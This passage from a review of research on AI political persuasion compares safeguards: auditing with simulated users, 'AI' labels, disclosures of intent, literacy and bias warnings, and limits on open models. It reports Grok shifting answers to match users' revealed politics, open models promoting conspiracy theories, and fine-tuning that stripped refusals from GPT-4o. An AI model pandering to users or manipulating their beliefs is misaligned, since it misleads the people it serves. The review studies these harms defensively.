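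Auditors can deal with this by posing as different kinds of people. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which other language models played users with various political views. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok was the only system tested that changed its answers about guns to match the views on abortion a user had revealed. Grok's behaviour also changed between releases, and the change disappeared from the average if refusals counted as neutral answers. The audit could not show whether xAI had intended it. An assistant with months of memory would be harder to test, because the auditor would first have to build a believable history.

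### Labels that say "AI"

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. Knowing this doesn't seem to protect people from persuasion, though they may want to know for other reasons.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. The message carried a label naming an expert AI as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed the increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval of about 2 points either way. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

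Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label in live conversation a week before the EU rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot given the levers study's most effective instruction. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. A likely reason the label didn't reduce persuasion is that at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

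*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes some studies in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can rate an argument lower for its source and still move towards its conclusion. Labels may matter more when the deception is about identity. A fake dating profile would fail if it were labelled as AI, so a fraudster would not add the label.

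### Warnings about motive

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label with an explanation that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide this aim. They could also read the opening of those instructions, word for word. Support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants argued back more in their heads and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, so campaigns have a reason to avoid such disclosures unless the law requires them. Even if it did, someone would need to check that the stated instructions were the real ones.

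A general warning may work almost as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences that models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked to either GPT-4.1 about housing or Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions.

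The warning reduced opinion change by an average of 48% (37% to 60%) across topics on which the chatbots' effects varied widely. The average reduction in points was only about 2 out of 100. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference beyond the general warning. People's trust in AI as a whole did not fall significantly, which is some evidence that the warning did not just make them suspicious of everything.

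Not every warning works. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, shoppers chose sponsored books slightly less often when they were shown a warning and "Sponsored" labels, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps this was because they had little to lose by taking the chatbot's advice.

All these warnings came just before a single conversation. People may stop reading a notice they see every day, as they do with security warnings on computers. Researchers are also designing tools that point out manipulation as it happens, including those in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) and *AI Watchdog* (2026). Such tools need a reliable detector, but the detector Google DeepMind used to count manipulative tactics often failed on difficult cases.

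### When a warning blocks the truth

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings against a chatbot meant to help people. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade participants of the economists' view without making anything up.

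Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added true facts about Sam Altman's political ties and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. This version reduced the correction of participants' views by 28% (16% to 40%). Of those who saw it, 22% abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. Those who saw it also wrote and argued more, so the smaller correction was not due to inattention. A milder note that all AI systems may have some bias had no detectable effect.

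A politician could therefore make an accurate chatbot less persuasive by calling it biased, even if the charge is unfair. Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on useful persuasion, such as chatbots that correct false beliefs or encourage vaccination. If the warning also halved the effect of these chatbots, it would reduce the benefits of AI persuasion along with the harms.

Safety training can have a similar cost. It may be why participants in Google DeepMind's trials found Gemini less helpful on health.

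### What still works on an open model

Anyone who downloads an open model can change its training and instructions in private. Begmuratov ran part of the Attempt to Persuade Eval on four open models in early 2026 and found that they tried to promote conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time. Training a model to refuse would not help for long, because fine-tuning can undo it. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, despite filters that an open model lacks. Refusals on harmful topics fell from between 9% and 39% to 2% or less.

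| Safeguard | Does it work if someone runs an open model privately? | Effect on useful persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing extreme requests | No, fine-tuning can remove it | Probably small if the list of topics is narrow |
| Requiring accuracy | No, the operator can remove it | No clear loss when correcting conspiracy beliefs |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | No, there is no account to close | Untested |
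| Limits on personal data | Only if the operator obeys the law | Probably small, as profiles add little |
| Outside audits | Only if auditors can reach the chatbot | None directly |
| "AI" label | Only if the operator adds it | None detected on policy opinions |
| Disclosure of intent | Only if the operator is honest | Probably weakens honest campaigns too |
| General literacy warning | Yes, if people get it from another source | Untested |
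| Warning of bias against one's party | Yes, if people get it from another source | Cuts correction of false beliefs by 28% |

Schools, broadcasters or election officials could give the literacy warning without help from whoever runs the chatbot. Its effect would have to last until the person used a persuasive AI, perhaps months later, and nobody has tested whether it does. Researchers also need to know whether the warning makes people more discerning or only more stubborn. They could test this with Costello and colleagues' design, which randomly assigns people to a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory or one that debunks it, by showing half of each group the warning first.
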